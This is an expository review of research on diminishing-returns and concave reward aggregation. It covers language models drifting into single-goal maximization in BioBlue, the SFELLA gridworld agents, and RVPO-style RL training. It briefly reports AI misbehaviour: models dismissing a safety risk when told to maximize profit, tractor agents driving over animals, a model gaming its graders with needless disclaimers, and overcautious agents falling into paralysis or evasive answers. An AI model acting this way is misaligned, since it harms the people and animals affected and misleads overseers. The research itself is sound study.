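People who worry about AI systems maximizing one thing without limit have mostly focused on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to get more reward. Many people expect language models to be less prone to this behavior because they learn mainly by predicting text. In a review with Smith and Klassert, Roland Pihlakas had already argued for concave combinations of goals, in which further gains on any one goal count for less. The new experiments tested whether a model would act on diminishing returns if simply told about them.

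### Four simulations in text

Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, with ten runs of 100 steps per model on each task. At each step, the model received a few numbers, replied with how much to harvest or consume, and then received the new numbers and a separate reward for each goal. Its input also included its earlier moves, though the latest numbers were enough to choose well.

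| Task | What the model decides | What the rewards favour |
|---|---|---|
| Sustainability | How many potatoes to take from a stock that regrows | A good, steady harvest that leaves enough to regrow |
| One target | How much to consume | Keeping one level near its target despite random changes |
| Two targets | How much to consume for each of two separate levels | Keeping both levels near their targets |
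| Diminishing returns | How to divide up to 10 units between two goals | High and balanced totals |

The task with diminishing returns closely resembles the ten-hours example. The totals start at *A* = 110 and *B* = 120. At each step the model picks whole numbers *a* and *b*, neither below zero and together no more than 10, and the totals become

*A* + *a* and *B* + *b*

The reward for each goal is proportional to the increase in the logarithm of its total, so harvesting *a* units of the first goal when its total is *A* earns a reward proportional to ln((*A* + *a*)/*A*). Both goals yield the same amount per unit of effort, so the best policy is to make the two totals equal and then harvest five units of each.

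### From balance to a single goal

In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku made the following choices. The last column shows how much reward a small increase in *B* would have earned, compared with an equal increase in *A*.

| Step | Harvest of *A* and *B* | Total of *A* | Total of *B* | Value of more *B*, relative to *A* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 7 | 113 | 127 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 5, 5 | 128 | 142 | 0.9 |
| 7 | 8, 2 | 149 | 151 | 1.0 |
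| 10 | 9, 1 | 176 | 154 | 1.1 |
| 11 | 10, 0 | 186 | 154 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 10, 0 | 1,076 | 154 | 7.0 |

Up to step 7, the model was right to favour *A*, because *A* had fallen behind. It kept favouring *A* after the totals were almost equal, and from step 11 it harvested nothing else. This mistake mattered little at first, when harvesting *B* would have brought only slightly more benefit, but by the end *B* would have brought seven times as much.

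If a rise of 1 in the natural logarithm counts as 100 points, this run scored about 253 points, and an even split would have scored about 336. The two totals add up to 1,230 either way, so a rule that counted every unit equally would score both results the same. Because the model used its full allowance at every step, the lopsided result is also Pareto-efficient, like that of the agent with 30 units of money and no wellbeing.

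Pihlakas and Kuriakose also needed a penalty for imbalance, because the logarithms reward only the final balance. Each step's reward is a difference between two logarithms, and over a whole run these differences add up to ln(final total / starting total), whatever the order of the harvests. A model could put everything into *A* for 50 steps and everything into *B* for the next 50, finishing at 610 and 620. It would earn the same from the logarithms as a model that harvested five of each throughout, although halfway through it would have had 610 of one and 120 of the other. The experiment measures imbalance as the gap between the two totals, minus 2. In Claude's run, this was 0 at step 7 and 920 at step 100.

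A penalty on the gap between the two goals, like a penalty on variance, can make a rule prefer less of one goal even when it gains nothing in the other. This does little harm in this task because the model can always harvest *B* instead. Pihlakas (2025) notes in *Black-box interpretability methodology blueprint* that the rewards turned negative in runaway runs, but the models carried on.

### A hint to balance

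In the prompt for this task, Pihlakas and Kuriakose explained that each further unit of a goal brings less reward and asked the model to aim for the best rewards, but they did not say how to weigh one goal's reward against the other's. Some of the failures may therefore reflect an incomplete instruction. To address this, they tried another version of the prompt, adding one sentence to tell the model that balancing the totals was beneficial.

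The hint improved performance notably but did not prevent every failure. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini started with five units of each goal, then shifted one unit from *A* to *B* at each step until it reached 0 and 10. It repeated that choice for the remaining 95 steps and finished with 125 of *A* and 1,105 of *B*. *B* had been ahead from the beginning, so none of these shifts helped the balance.

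In another run with the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku alternated between an even split and 6 units of *A* to 4 of *B*. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this as a failure too, because it favours one goal for no reason. But the totals ended at 659 and 571, which on the logarithmic scale scores only about half a point out of 336 below perfect balance. Under a concave rule, a slight imbalance scores almost the same as perfect balance, so there is little reason to call it over-optimizing.

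### One target, two targets and a potato field

Both models usually kept a single level close to its target. With two levels to manage, they often pushed one far too high. Each level changes by the amount the model consumes plus a random amount that can be negative, so a model that overshoots can only wait for the level to fall.

GPT-4o mini began one of these runs well, but at step 42 it started consuming too much for the second level, which finished 227 above its target of 100. In another run, it increased its consumption for that level by 5 units at a time until it reached 325 in a single step, and the level ended 10,978 above target. It still managed the first level competently. When that level was 6 below target at step 99, the model consumed exactly 6 units for it at step 100.

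That precision makes general confusion an unlikely explanation. The failure also differs from the collapse onto one goal. Consuming too much for the second level took nothing from the first, because supplies were unlimited and the levels were independent. The excess instead harmed the second level, which the model was trying to maintain, because that level had a right amount. At other times the models stopped correcting one of the levels, and once they neglected both.

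On the potato task, Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too much for the stock to regrow well but did not wipe it out. GPT-4o mini let the stock grow and then took too little. Late in one run, it cycled through harvests of 2, 3 and 4 potatoes while the stock refilled to 20 every time. Taking 4 at every step would have provided more food and a steadier harvest without reducing the stock. GPT-4o mini underperformed here, so the same model could do too little on one task and far too much on another.

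### Why the models might drift

Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that a model may start to imitate its own recent moves instead of following the instructions. The failed runs fit this well, because harvests of 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, or consumption that rises by 5 each time, look like continuations of a sequence. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports a related problem called self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier errors make further errors more likely, and also finds it on more realistic tasks for AI agents.

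Self-imitation does not explain why the models could handle a single target, since that task produced an equally long history to imitate. In a later version of *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose favour a form of this explanation but leave open why the failures appear only with several goals. A useful test would hide the history and show the model only the current numbers. If self-imitation causes the failures, the model should then keep the goals in balance. Pihlakas proposed this in June 2025, along with regular reminders of the goal and a way to return the conversation to a point before the failure, but the proposal contains no results.

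Another suggestion is that models fall back on maximizing when they are uncertain, because reinforcement learning usually treats more reward as better. This would explain the overshooting, but again not why models succeed with one target. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also consider whether long, repetitive tasks push a model's internal state towards erratic behaviour, somewhat as boredom or stress might in people, though they warn against taking that comparison too literally.

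Pihlakas and Kuriakose's remaining explanation is that developers may train models on weighted sums of rewards, which often favour giving everything to one goal. They point to a 2022 Anthropic paper that combined helpfulness and harmlessness with linear weights, and suggest that training on concave combinations would make balance the best strategy.

This explanation is possible, but the tasks support it only weakly. With equal weights on the harvested units, every way of dividing 10 units gives the same total, so a weighted sum would permit the collapse without encouraging it. In the task with two targets, the reward for each level is highest at its own target, so a weighted sum of the two rewards is highest when both levels are on target and would not encourage overshooting. The explanation is more plausible if training taught the models to add up raw amounts and ignore how the rewards change.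 Testing this would require comparing models trained under the two kinds of rule, which Pihlakas and Kuriakose did not do.

### Two models from 2024

It is hard to tell how common these failures were, because Pihlakas and Kuriakose published raw data and selected stretches of runs illustrating each pattern, but no failure rates. Some runs stayed balanced to the end. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that models usually did not recover once they had switched to a single goal. They avoided averages because one run might favour *A* and another *B*, and the average would look balanced. That is a good reason not to average the totals, but they could still have counted how many of the ten runs failed.

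Both models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun on models from 2026. Current models complete far longer and more complicated tasks, so they may well handle this one. The results still show that a model can follow a correct description of diminishing returns in its prompt for a while and then stop.

### Money and profit against someone's wellbeing

The goals in those simulations were abstract quantities. Other experiments, some with much newer models, give a model a commercial goal that conflicts with someone's safety or life.

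*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how eight models responded to ambiguous signs of a possible safety violation at a company. Across 3,600 trials, the prompts were identical except that some told the model to maximize profitability. That instruction made models 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk and 13.9 points less likely to recommend telling the board. In their written reasoning, models acknowledged the concern and then used profit to justify setting it aside. In *ManagerBench* (2025), where an AI manager must choose between its operational goals and avoiding harm, models also recognized the harm but put the goal first.

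In *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), nine models each drove two simulated tractors that collected corn. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or use fuel to go around it, usually 2 units out of a starting supply of about 200. Hitting a rock used up 10 units, and every model avoided almost all the rocks, so the models evidently understood the controls.

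Each model played 30 shifts with a briefing that listed morality among its team's scoring criteria and 30 with a briefing that left it out. When morality was listed, GPT-5.6 Terra drove over 0.4% of the animals and GPT-4o mini drove over 98.8%. GPT-4o mini is one of the two models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested, so its behaviour may be a poor guide to that of newer models. But the newer models' behaviour also depended heavily on the briefing. Five of the six reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, killed fewer than 6% of the animals when the briefing mentioned morality, but all six killed more than 84% when it did not.

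Like the uneaten chocolates, the fuel they saved had almost no use. The tractors carried enough to bring in the whole harvest without hitting anything, and none ever ran out. GPT-5.6 Terra, which killed only three animals, also brought in the most corn. Under a rule with diminishing returns to fuel, the extra fuel would have counted for almost nothing. But such a rule would have protected the animals only if their lives were also among its goals, and they were not under the briefing without morality.

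Even with morality in the briefing, the share of animals killed rose from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash when Brazilek and colleagues added four lines about how the tractor works. Unrelated text of the same length made no difference. The models could not have been imitating their earlier decisions, because a fresh copy made each decision without seeing the previous ones. Some of the apparent kindness may have been concern for property, since every model killed wild animals more often than farm animals.

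Tests like these can also build a weighted sum into their own scoring. *EcoGym* (2026) includes a simulated freelance career in which an agent earns money while its skill, energy and stress change. Its composite score is

*w*₁ × money + *w*₂ × (*λ*ₛ × skill + *λ*ₑ × energy + *λ*ᵣ × (maximum stress − stress))

The formula limits how much low stress can add to this score, but not how much money can. As long as the agent survives, enough income makes up for any amount of stress. An agent that worked itself to exhaustion for high pay could therefore score well on a measure meant to reward a sustainable career.

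## Game-playing agents trained on concave sums

*BioBlue* describes diminishing returns to language models only in a prompt. *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) instead builds a concave rule into how an agent chooses its actions. In an earlier workshop paper, *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, they described this as a first for low-impact AI, which tries to limit an agent's side effects. But Matthias Rolf had already trained an agent on a concave sum in 2020, with a method called MORE (multi-objective reward exponentials).

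A reinforcement learning agent learns how much future reward to expect from each action in each situation. It mostly picks the action with the highest expected reward, but sometimes picks at random to keep exploring. When it has several goals, it learns a separate expectation for each and needs an aggregation rule to compare actions.

### Logarithms for gains, exponentials for losses

Smith and colleagues tried several rules and preferred one they call SFELLA (split-function exp-log loss aversion). If *x* is the reward the agent expects on a goal, that goal's score is

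*f*(*x*) = ln(1 + *x*) when *x* is above zero

*f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) otherwise

The agent adds up these scores and takes the action with the highest total. The two curves meet at zero with the same slope. A small improvement to a goal is worth a tenth as much at 9 as at 0, and about 20 times as much at −3 as at 0.

Among losses, the sum acts like a soft minimum, a smooth rule that gives most weight to the weakest goals. When every goal's score *x* is below zero, ranking actions by the sum is the same as ranking them by −ln(e^(−*x*₁) + … + e^(−*x*ₙ)). This number is never above the lowest *x* and never more than ln *n* below it. For (−3, −1) it is −3.13, which is almost entirely determined by the worse goal. Among gains, the sum gives much less weight to the weakest goal. It ranks (3, 200), at 6.7, above (10, 10), at 4.8, whereas a strict minimum would rank (10, 10) higher.

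SFELLA is monotone, but some soft minimums are not. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) describes smooth versions of the maximum and minimum, using a weighted average for the maximum. The matching minimum gives each score *J* a weight of e^(−*αJ*), where *α* sets the sharpness. At *α* = 1, its value is 0.27 for (0, 1) but less than 0.001 for (0, 10), so an agent with scores of (0, 10) would do better by throwing away nine units of the second score.

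### Bottles, boxes and doors

The test tasks and the main rival method come from Vamplew and colleagues' *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety* (2021). Each task is a small grid with a primary goal, such as a quick delivery, and an impact goal, which penalizes the agent for disturbing its surroundings.

- In BreakableBottles, the agent carries two bottles down a corridor. It can take both at once, but then it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each square along the way.
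- UnbreakableBottles is the same, except that the agent can pick up a dropped bottle.
- In Sokoban, a box blocks the way. The quick solution pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good. A slower one pushes it somewhere the agent can move it back from.
- In Doors, the agent can walk around, or go straight through two doors and either close them or leave them open.

In the rival method, the agent first looks for actions that meet a threshold for impact, then chooses among them by the primary goal. Smith and colleagues trained each agent for 5,000 rounds and repeated this 100 times. They judged the agents by a separate, hidden score that heavily penalized bottles left on the floor, boxes against walls and open doors.

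| Task | SFELLA, while learning | Thresholded, while learning | Plain sum, while learning | SFELLA, after training | Thresholded, after training | Plain sum, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 6.54 | 1.81 | 1.48 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 27.42 |
| Doors | 4.38 | 3.87 | −0.47 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.99 | 27.09 | 28.76 | 43.64 | 43.63 | 43.70 |
| Sokoban | −10.29 | 10.76 | −14.97 | 4.36 | 40.00 | −4.00 |

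SFELLA learned faster than the thresholded method on three of the four tasks, but by a wide margin only on BreakableBottles. On UnbreakableBottles, the plain sum did better than both. According to the paper's abstract, SFELLA reached the same optimal performance after learning, but it did not do so on Sokoban. In the workshop paper, SFELLA had scored slightly higher than the thresholded method on Sokoban while learning, at 11.06, so its performance on that task may be fragile.

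The thresholded agent learned BreakableBottles slowly because it sometimes got stuck holding two bottles. It could not put one down, and every step towards the destination risked breaking a bottle. Since it prioritized avoiding impact over reaching the destination, it stayed where it was. It stopped getting into this position only as it made fewer random choices. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) also reports that earlier methods of this type can fail to reach their goal, and proposes fixes.

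SFELLA always gives some weight to finishing the task. To check whether its smoothness helped, Smith and colleagues rounded the expected impact before applying the curve. On BreakableBottles, SFELLA's score while learning fell to 4.08 when they rounded to the nearest whole number and to 1.39 when they rounded to the nearest hundred.

### What a tenfold change in reward does

In the Doors task, the agent gets 50 points for arriving and loses a point for every move but the last. Leaving both doors open takes 6 moves and scores 45 on the primary goal and −1 on impact. Closing them takes 8 moves and scores 43 and 0. The plain sum is 44 for leaving them open and 43 for closing them, so an agent maximizing it leaves them open. SFELLA gives ln 46 + (1 − e) = 2.11 for leaving them open and ln 44 = 3.78 for closing them, so its agent closes them.

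Smith and colleagues changed the size of a reward and expected SFELLA to cope better than the thresholded method. These are the scores after training on Doors, where 43 means the agent closes the doors and 25 means it leaves them open.

| Impact reward multiplied by | SFELLA | Thresholded | Plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 43 | 43 | 25 |
| 10 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
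| 100 | 43 | 43 | 43 |

On this task, SFELLA still works after a tenfold reduction in scale, while the thresholded method fails, but a hundredfold reduction makes SFELLA fail too. Results across all four tasks were mixed, and Smith and colleagues concluded that SFELLA's main advantage was not in handling changes of scale.

The plain sum also improved as the impact reward grew, and with that reward multiplied by 100, it scored within 0.1 of the best result in the first table on every task, including Sokoban. These tasks therefore don't show that an agent needs a concave rule. Each has one best way to behave, and a weighted sum finds it with a suitable weight. SFELLA's advantage is that it did well on three tasks without anyone choosing a weight.

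One aim of this work was to protect against Goodhart's law. Smith and colleagues reason that if no single goal can dominate, no single measure will be optimized too hard, but they say they did not test this. The closest evidence comes from Doors, where the impact reward understates the harm, subtracting 1 point where the hidden score subtracts 20, and SFELLA's agent still closes the doors. But a reward that is too small is a mild fault compared with one that an agent can exploit, and the curve does not protect a goal that has no reward.

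### Adding first or curving first

SFELLA applies its curve to the total reward the agent expects. This resembles the ex ante method for the priority view, which averages before scoring. *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2021) also tests applying the curve to each reward as it arrives. With that change, SFELLA lost its advantage on BreakableBottles and did much worse than the thresholded method on Doors.

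They expected the two versions to learn at different speeds but agree in the long run. When rewards add up over many steps, though, the versions can favour different actions. Suppose opening a door lowers the impact score by 1 and closing it raises the score by 1. If the agent curves the total, the two changes cancel. If it curves each reward separately, opening the door counts as −1.72 and closing it as only +0.69 (ln 2), while the extra move counts as another −1.72. An agent that curves each reward therefore has little reason to repair harm it has already done.

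### Food, water and gold

A foraging task from Rolf's work is a better test of balance. The agent moves between a food square and a water square, and collecting one resource uses up some of the other. The agent trained on the plain sum settled on one resource, like the equal-weight agent in the ten-hours example.

MORE scores every goal by −e^(−*x*). Apart from a constant, SFELLA uses the same curve for losses. MORE also uses it for gains, so no gain can add more than 1 point. The two agents behaved almost identically with food and water. SFELLA's agent spent 57% of its time on water and 11% on food, and MORE's spent 56% and 11%.

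Smith and colleagues then added a gold square. Gold never ran down, but collecting it used up food and water. When a visit to the gold square yielded as much gold as a visit to the food square yielded food, both agents almost ignored the gold square. When it yielded 16 times as much, SFELLA's agent spent 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and MORE's spent 40. SFELLA's agent gave up only about 2 units of food and water per 1,000 steps for the extra gold.

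MORE's agent visited the gold square less often once the yield passed a certain level, because every visit left it with less food and water, and a few visits earned most of the 1 point available. Whether it collected too little depends on whether gold is worth so little after the first few units. An agent whose gains are all capped at a low level will pass up large opportunities to avoid small losses.

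SFELLA's agent also spent less time travelling between squares. Smith and colleagues suggest that MORE puts more pressure on its agent to stay balanced at every moment, so the agent keeps switching, while SFELLA allows its agent to run short temporarily and make up for it later.

### When every option harms something

SFELLA's curve for losses is so steep that an agent may not act. The table shows how much the agent must gain on one goal to offset a loss on another.

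| Loss on one goal | Score for the loss | Gain needed under SFELLA | Gain needed under MORE's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.65 | 0.91 | 1.05 |
| 1 | −1.72 | 4.6 | No gain is enough |
| 2 | −6.39 | 594 | No gain is enough |
| 3 | −19.1 | 194 million | No gain is enough |

Suppose the agent can always do nothing, and that this scores zero on every goal. It will accept a loss of 0.5 on one goal for a gain of 1 on another. But it will turn down a plan that loses 3 on one goal and gains 100 on each of four others, because diminishing returns reduce the gains to a total of 18.5 points, which the penalty for the loss outweighs. If every alternative to doing nothing involves a loss of that size, the agent does nothing, which Smith and colleagues call "decision paralysis".

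The danger grows with the number of goals. If an action has an independent 5% chance of harming each of 50 goals, it has a 92% chance of harming at least one. Smith and colleagues argue in their workshop paper that with dozens of goals, a strict minimum would usually favour doing nothing. A soft minimum helps when the harms are small, since enough gains can outweigh them, but it hardly helps with a loss of 3.

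The agent avoids a real loss by doing nothing, so its inaction is not simply underperformance. Because SFELLA is monotone, the agent would never stay idle if some plan improved one goal and harmed none. Most people would call the refusal caution if a loss of 3 means that somebody dies, but if it means three broken bottles, the agent is giving up a great deal to prevent very little harm.

The formula doesn't distinguish these cases because its results depend on the units. If we record every goal in units ten times as large, the loss of 3 becomes 0.3, and the gain needed to offset it falls from 194 million to 4.2, both measured in the old units. Smith and colleagues designed the curve for values mostly between −3 and 3, but rewards in their tasks reached 50. They suggest rescaling each goal so that the average size of its rewards, ignoring sign, is 1, but they had not yet tried this. Rescaling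 would put the goals on a similar numerical scale, but it wouldn't show how bad a loss on any of them is.

SFELLA was too cautious when Smith and colleagues multiplied the impact reward by 100 in UnbreakableBottles. It scored 39.37 after training, while the plain sum scored 43.62. The agent could have picked up any bottle it dropped, so prioritizing avoiding drops over almost everything else was a poor policy.

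The proposed remedy for paralysis is for the agent to ask a human when SFELLA rejects a plan that a plain sum would have chosen and no other workable plan remains. If both rules rank doing nothing highest, it need not ask. This test is sensible because the two rules give different results when the choice depends on how much a loss matters, which is a question for people. But the plain sum also depends on the units used for each goal, and an agent with dozens of goals might ask constantly. The proposal also assumes that waiting is harmless. In the foraging task, food and water run down even when the agent collects nothing, so doing nothing eventually becomes a loss too.

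### From safety to fairness

Much of the later research on concave rules for learning agents is about fairness between goals or users. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that maximizing only the lowest score is often inefficient. It builds on a 2020 method using a generalized Gini function, which gives the most weight to the goal with the lowest score. The paper also finds that agents treat goals more fairly when they can respond to past imbalances, much as SFELLA's agent made up for temporary shortages.

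*FairDICE* (2025) trains agents on concave rules using only recorded data, so they don't have to make mistakes in the real world while they learn. *AETDICE* (2026) presents a more general framework for rules that are not weighted sums. *[Re] FairDICE* (2026), a replication study, describes the sum of logarithms as a common measure of fairness. That sum avoids SFELLA's steep penalties only because it can't score losses, since negative numbers have no logarithm.

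Concave rules also make learning harder. To improve, an agent needs to know the slope of the curve at its current level of reward, but it has only noisy estimates of that level. If the true level is 2, the slope of the logarithm is 0.5. If the agent's estimates are 1 half the time and 3 the other half, they are right on average, but the slopes average 0.67, so the agent overrates further gains on that goal. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* gives the first proof that a standard family of learning methods can overcome this bias with the least possible data, an amount that grows roughly with the square of the precision required.

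## Language models trained on concave combinations of rewards

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to each prompt, and other programs score them. Some check a simple rule, such as whether the response follows a required format. Others are language models that judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or complete. Each score is a reward channel. The training algorithm combines the channels into one number per response, then adjusts the model so that responses with above-average numbers become more likely.

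### How an average hides a failure

Most developers combine the channels by adding or averaging them. A popular algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), adds up the raw scores, so a channel with large scores can outweigh the rest. Group Decoupled Policy Optimization (GDPO) first converts a response's score on each channel to the number of standard deviations above or below its group's average, then averages the results across channels.

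Suppose one response has a standard score of 1 for correctness and −1 for safety, while another has 0 for both. Both average 0, so GDPO encourages them equally. *RVPO* (Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra, 2026), a paper from Apple, calls this "constraint neglect". In its experiments, a model with 7 billion parameters trained with GDPO on medical questions scored 43.1% for communication but only 12.3% for completeness. Averaging may not be the only cause, since completeness could be harder to learn.

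*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) proposed an earlier remedy, which replaces each reward *r* with ln σ(*r* − *r*₀). Here *r*₀ is the reward of a reference response, and σ converts the difference into the probability that people would prefer the new response. Adding these logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so if the judgments are independent, the sum reflects the chance that a response is good in every respect. A response with a 90% chance of beating the reference on helpfulness and a 90% chance on harmlessness has an 81% chance of beating it on both. One with chances of 45% and 99% has only a 45% chance, although the raw rewards of the two responses add up to the same total. The curve flattens once a response beats the reference, so the choice of reference matters. When training for helpfulness,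 using a fixed reference of zero worked worse than using the raw reward.

### A curve from the economics of bread

In *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025) borrowed a curve from economics. They started from the Inada conditions, which describe how the benefit a person gets from a good, such as bread, changes with the amount they have. More bread always helps, but with diminishing returns. The benefit of another piece falls towards zero as the supply grows without limit, and rises without limit as the supply runs out.

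Their transformation has a threshold τ, above which a reward counts as satisfactory:

*f*(*r*) = *U*(*r* − τ + 1) when *r* is above τ

*f*(*r*) = *β*(*r* − τ) otherwise

Atkinson's formula is based on the function *U*(*c*) = (*c*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), or ln *c* when γ = 1, where γ corresponds to inequality aversion. After trying several settings, they chose τ = 0, *β* = 2 and γ = 1. These values give ln(1 + *r*) for rewards above zero, the same curve SFELLA uses for gains, and 2*r* for rewards below zero.

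The result is monotone, but it doesn't meet the condition about running out of bread, because the slope below the threshold is never steeper than 2. The transformation also applies only to the harmlessness reward. Two extra units of helpfulness can therefore make up for each unit of harm, however harmful the response already is. The rule increases the penalty for neglecting harmlessness but doesn't prevent a model from doing so.

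They trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on transformed rewards, using Anthropic's public data on which responses people find more helpful or harmless. A larger Gemma model then compared its responses with those of a model trained on the plain sum. Excluding ties, the model trained on transformed rewards won 75% of comparisons on harmlessness and 52% on helpfulness. On harmlessness, 55% of comparisons were ties, so it won about 34% of all comparisons and lost about 11%.

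The version that Maura-Rivero and colleagues presented at a workshop in 2026 has the same results. Both versions also include tests of each half of the curve alone. In this table, a tie counts as half a win, so a win rate of 0.50 means no better than the plain sum.

| Harmlessness reward | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns above zero, double penalty below | 0.61 | 0.52 |
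| Diminishing returns only | 0.57 | 0.27 |
| Double penalty only | 0.57 | 0.59 |

Diminishing returns alone made the model much less helpful because it began giving evasive answers. The formula doesn't explain this evasiveness. Without the double penalty, harmlessness never counts for more than it does in the plain sum, so training should have encouraged evasion less. The double penalty alone did nearly as well as the full curve on harmlessness and better on helpfulness. The experiment therefore supports penalizing bad scores more heavily but gives little support for discounting good ones.

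The model trained on the plain sum also exploited its graders. When asked about food and culture, it added that it was not a doctor and that its answer was no substitute for medical advice. Diminishing returns make each further disclaimer earn less reward, which might discourage this padding. But the model trained with diminishing returns alone gave evasive answers, which suggests that flattening the reward is not enough.

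### From the average to the minimum

RVPO, short for Reward-Variance Policy Optimization, keeps GDPO's standard scores but replaces their average with a soft minimum. If a response has standard scores *Z*₁ to *Z*ₘ on *m* channels, its combined score is

*A* = −(1/*k*) ln[ (e^(−*kZ*₁) + … + e^(−*kZ*ₘ)) / *m* ]

The number *k* sets how much the weakest channels count. As *k* approaches zero, the result approaches the average, and as *k* grows without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The table applies the formula to the response with scores of 1 and −1. For the balanced response, which scores 0 on both channels, the result is 0 in every row.

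| *k* | Combined score of (1, −1) | Weight on the weaker channel |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (average) | 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | 73% |
| 1 | −0.43 | 88% |
| 2 | −0.66 | 98% |
| Infinite (strict minimum) | −1 | 100% |

For any finite *k*, every channel has some weight, so raising any channel's standard score raises the combined reward. Under the strict minimum, only improving the weakest channel raises it.

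Montero and colleagues cite Atkinson and show that their formula belongs to the same family as his. Atkinson's formula doesn't allow negative numbers, and standard scores can be negative, so they first convert each score *Z* to e^*Z*. RVPO's score is the logarithm of a power mean of these converted numbers, with exponent −*k*. Atkinson's equivalent level is a power mean with exponent 1 − ε, so the two power means match when ε = 1 + *k*. Heitzig and Potham's objective for sharing power among people has the same form, with bits in place of standard scores.

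On this scale, averaging the standard scores corresponds to ε = 1, the geometric mean. GDPO is therefore a weighted sum of standard scores but a concave rule for their exponentials, so whether a rule is concave depends on the scale used to measure the goals.

### Five training runs for each method

The main test used about 20,000 medical prompts, each with 5 to 17 criteria. The model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and GPT-4o mini marked every criterion as met or not. Montero and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes for 300 steps, with *k* rising from 0.5 to 2, and repeated each run with five random seeds. Every 50 steps they tested the model on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical questions with its own scoring criteria.

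Each cell gives the average of the best scores the five runs reached, followed by the average at the end of training.

| Training rule | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of standard scores (GDPO) | 0.178, 0.111 | 0.192, 0.022 | 0.207, 0.042 |
| RVPO | 0.180, 0.154 | 0.214, 0.152 | 0.254, 0.217 |
| Strict minimum | 0.180, 0.136 | 0.190, 0.041 | 0.243, 0.157 |
| Average minus variance | 0.172, 0.023 | 0.215, 0.160 | 0.222, 0.153 |
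| Weighted sum of raw scores | 0.179, 0.064 | 0.213, 0.035 | 0.232, 0.039 |
| One overall grade from the judge | 0.167, 0.072 | 0.196, 0.160 | 0.242, 0.143 |

RVPO beat GDPO at every size, but it did not win every comparison. At 7B, subtracting the variance gave a slightly higher best score than RVPO, and both that method and the single overall grade had a final score of 0.160, compared with 0.152 for RVPO. These gaps are much smaller than the variation between runs. At 3B, RVPO's best score tied with that of the strict minimum.

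RVPO's advantage over averaging came mostly late in training. Its lead in best scores was 0.002 at 3B, 0.022 at 7B and 0.047 at 14B, while its lead in final scores was 0.043, 0.130 and 0.175 at the same sizes. At 14B, GDPO lost 80% of its best score by the end of training, and RVPO lost about 15%. GDPO's final scores at 14B averaged 0.042 with a standard deviation of 0.084. Four runs at zero and one at 0.21 would produce those figures, so most of the runs may have fallen to zero.

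### More in total, by giving up some of the lead

These results are relevant to the objection that avoiding over-optimization means accepting worse performance. RVPO scored higher on HealthBench than training on the average or weighted sum of the rewards, even though HealthBench's overall score adds up points for the criteria a response meets, with no bonus for balance.

In single runs at 7B, RVPO improved accuracy, completeness and awareness of context compared with GDPO, but lost some communication quality and instruction-following ability. Someone who cared only about clear writing would say it underperformed, though those losses allowed larger gains on other goals.

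If training worked perfectly and its criteria matched the test, no rule could produce a higher total than maximizing the total directly. RVPO's higher total must therefore come from reducing the effects of imperfect training or imperfect criteria, so it is not evidence that balance is valuable in itself. A developer who saves the model at its best point avoids most of the late decline anyway, so they would gain much less from RVPO.

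Another weakness is how Montero and colleagues chose the schedule for *k*. They tried several at 7B, with one run each, and compared scores on HealthBench itself. Raising *k* from 0.5 to 2 gave a final score of 0.204, but starting from 1 instead gave zero. Across the five seeds, the chosen schedule averaged only 0.152, so its first result was probably lucky. The 14B result is more convincing because they used the same schedule without adjusting it.

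Outside medicine, RVPO made little difference to the final results. When models learned to call software tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for format, they learned the format faster under RVPO. On a separate test of tool use, the 1.5B model scored 71.9% under both RVPO and GDPO, and the 3B model scored 80.4% under RVPO and 80.7% under GDPO. Single runs on graduate-level science questions also showed no clear advantage for RVPO.

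The strict minimum did better than averaging at 14B, but that may not hold in other settings. In *Focal Reward* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a rule based on the lowest-scoring criterion did worse than a plain average in all 18 comparisons.

### The variant that can reward a worse answer

RVPO's main formula comes close to the average minus *k*/2 times the variance only when *k* is small or the channels nearly agree. A variant called RVPO-explicit subtracts the variance directly, and like other penalties on unevenness, it is not monotone.

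When the penalty is 1, as in the medical test, improving a channel lowers the combined score once that channel is more than half a standard deviation above the average of the response's channels. Gaps of that size are common, because the typical spread between a response's channels was about 0.6 under GDPO.

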